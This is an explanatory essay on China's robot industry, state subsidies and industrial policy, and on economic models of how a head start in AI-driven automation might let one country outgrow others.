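Grant-Chapman and colleagues judge that China met or exceeded most of its 2025 targets for the robot industry. A decade ago China imported nearly three quarters of its robots, but Chinese makers now supply more than half. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, credits the Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and related policies with making China dominant in many components of common technology products. The commission adds that this also gives China an advantage in later products, because important innovations often happen on the factory floor.

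The success has been uneven. Chinese makers supply 80 percent of the robots in China's food and drink industry, but only 59 percent in electronics and 31 percent in the car industry, where Japanese and European firms were established first. Policy seems to have worked best where there was no strong foreign competitor to displace. The Chinese share of the whole market slipped in 2025.

Chinese governments put more than $20 billion into robotics in late 2024 and early 2025, equal to about 60 percent of what the country's industrial robot makers earned in 2024. Some of that money was loans and investment that the state may get back. A national fund aims to direct another $137 billion into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years. Cities such as Guangzhou have also paid 20 percent of the price for buyers of locally made robots.

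Subsidies also make the results harder to judge. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that firms have a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect the money, and that start-ups may inflate their sales. State buyers can also create demand that wouldn't otherwise exist. The state-owned phone company China Mobile bought $17 million of humanoids in 2025 from companies including Unitree, in which it also invests. Wang advises taking Beijing's numbers "seriously and not literally". Targets for the number of robots also don't measure whether the robots made factories more productive, which is the weakest part of the evidence on robots everywhere.

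Subsidised automation could keep Chinese prices low even if AI narrowed the difference in cost. A factory that has replaced workers with machines can't save much by cutting production, so it has reason to keep selling at any price that covers its materials and power. The TRAILS article warns that if many countries invest in such factories at once, they will produce more than customers want and sell the surplus abroad cheaply. Chinese solar firms already do something like this.

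American industrial policy has achieved less so far. Wang says the Biden administration's programme was so slow and bound by procedure that it built little before voters re-elected Trump. He is too harsh on construction, since spending on new factories more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, but manufacturing employment has kept falling. He also criticises a raid on a battery plant in Georgia, after which the government deported 300 Korean engineers. China, by contrast, spent decades welcoming managers from Apple and Tesla to train its workers, and the United States needs that kind of process knowledge from foreigners most.

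### What a head start would be worth

A head start would matter much more if machines could do all the work. Binder argues that if output doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much. This assumes that both countries start at the same size, but China's manufacturers already add about 1.6 times as much value as America's, or 3.2 times after allowing for lower Chinese prices. The table shows how American output would compare with China's once both were doubling every year.

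| American head start | US output as a multiple of China's, at market prices | After allowing for lower Chinese prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Binder measures physical output, so the last column is the better guide. By that measure, the United States would need a lead of about 20 months to match China's output, but Graylin estimates its lead in AI models at two to three months. If China had the two-year head start instead, it would produce about 13 times as much as the United States.

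The head start would also be worth less in the early years. Binder projects that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time, so a leader two years ahead would not yet have doubled its output when the follower began. Machine tools would be scarce at that stage, and China makes far more of its own. Binder warns that if the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. He also doubts that an agreement by both to abstain would last.

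In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the growth researcher Tom Davidson considers whether the leader's advantage might keep growing. In his model, larger economies grow faster because output goes into building more machine workers. Suppose two economies start at 100 and 80, growing at 5 and 4 percent a year, and each rate rises in proportion to the economy's size. After 15 years they reach 400 and 200, and after 19 years they reach 2,000 and 333.

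Davidson thinks trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade grow together, so a leader could outgrow the rest only if it, or its bloc, already had more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, or more than half with its allies. He finds it more convincing that followers can copy what the leader had to invent. Other countries can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on answers from the leader's AI. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

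Davidson expects that, by default, most manufacturing after AGI will take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI. This is because AI that can do only mental work is most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, for example, German manufacturers, who would use it to build robots in Germany, and those robots would then build more robots there.

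China has more factories than any other country, so the same reasoning suggests that it could trail in AI and still lead in industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this possibility and ask whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in a rapid industrial expansion. Such a government could, for instance, clear land and approve power plants faster, which would help when construction was limiting growth. The US could bar its companies from selling their best AI to Chinese factories, but Chinese models a few months behind would make up for much of the loss.

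A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human employee would know any secrets to leak. The commenter thought even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is a fair objection to assuming that technology will keep spreading as it has in the past. But a country with secret designs would still need machines and parts to build them, and the United States imports half of its machine tools.
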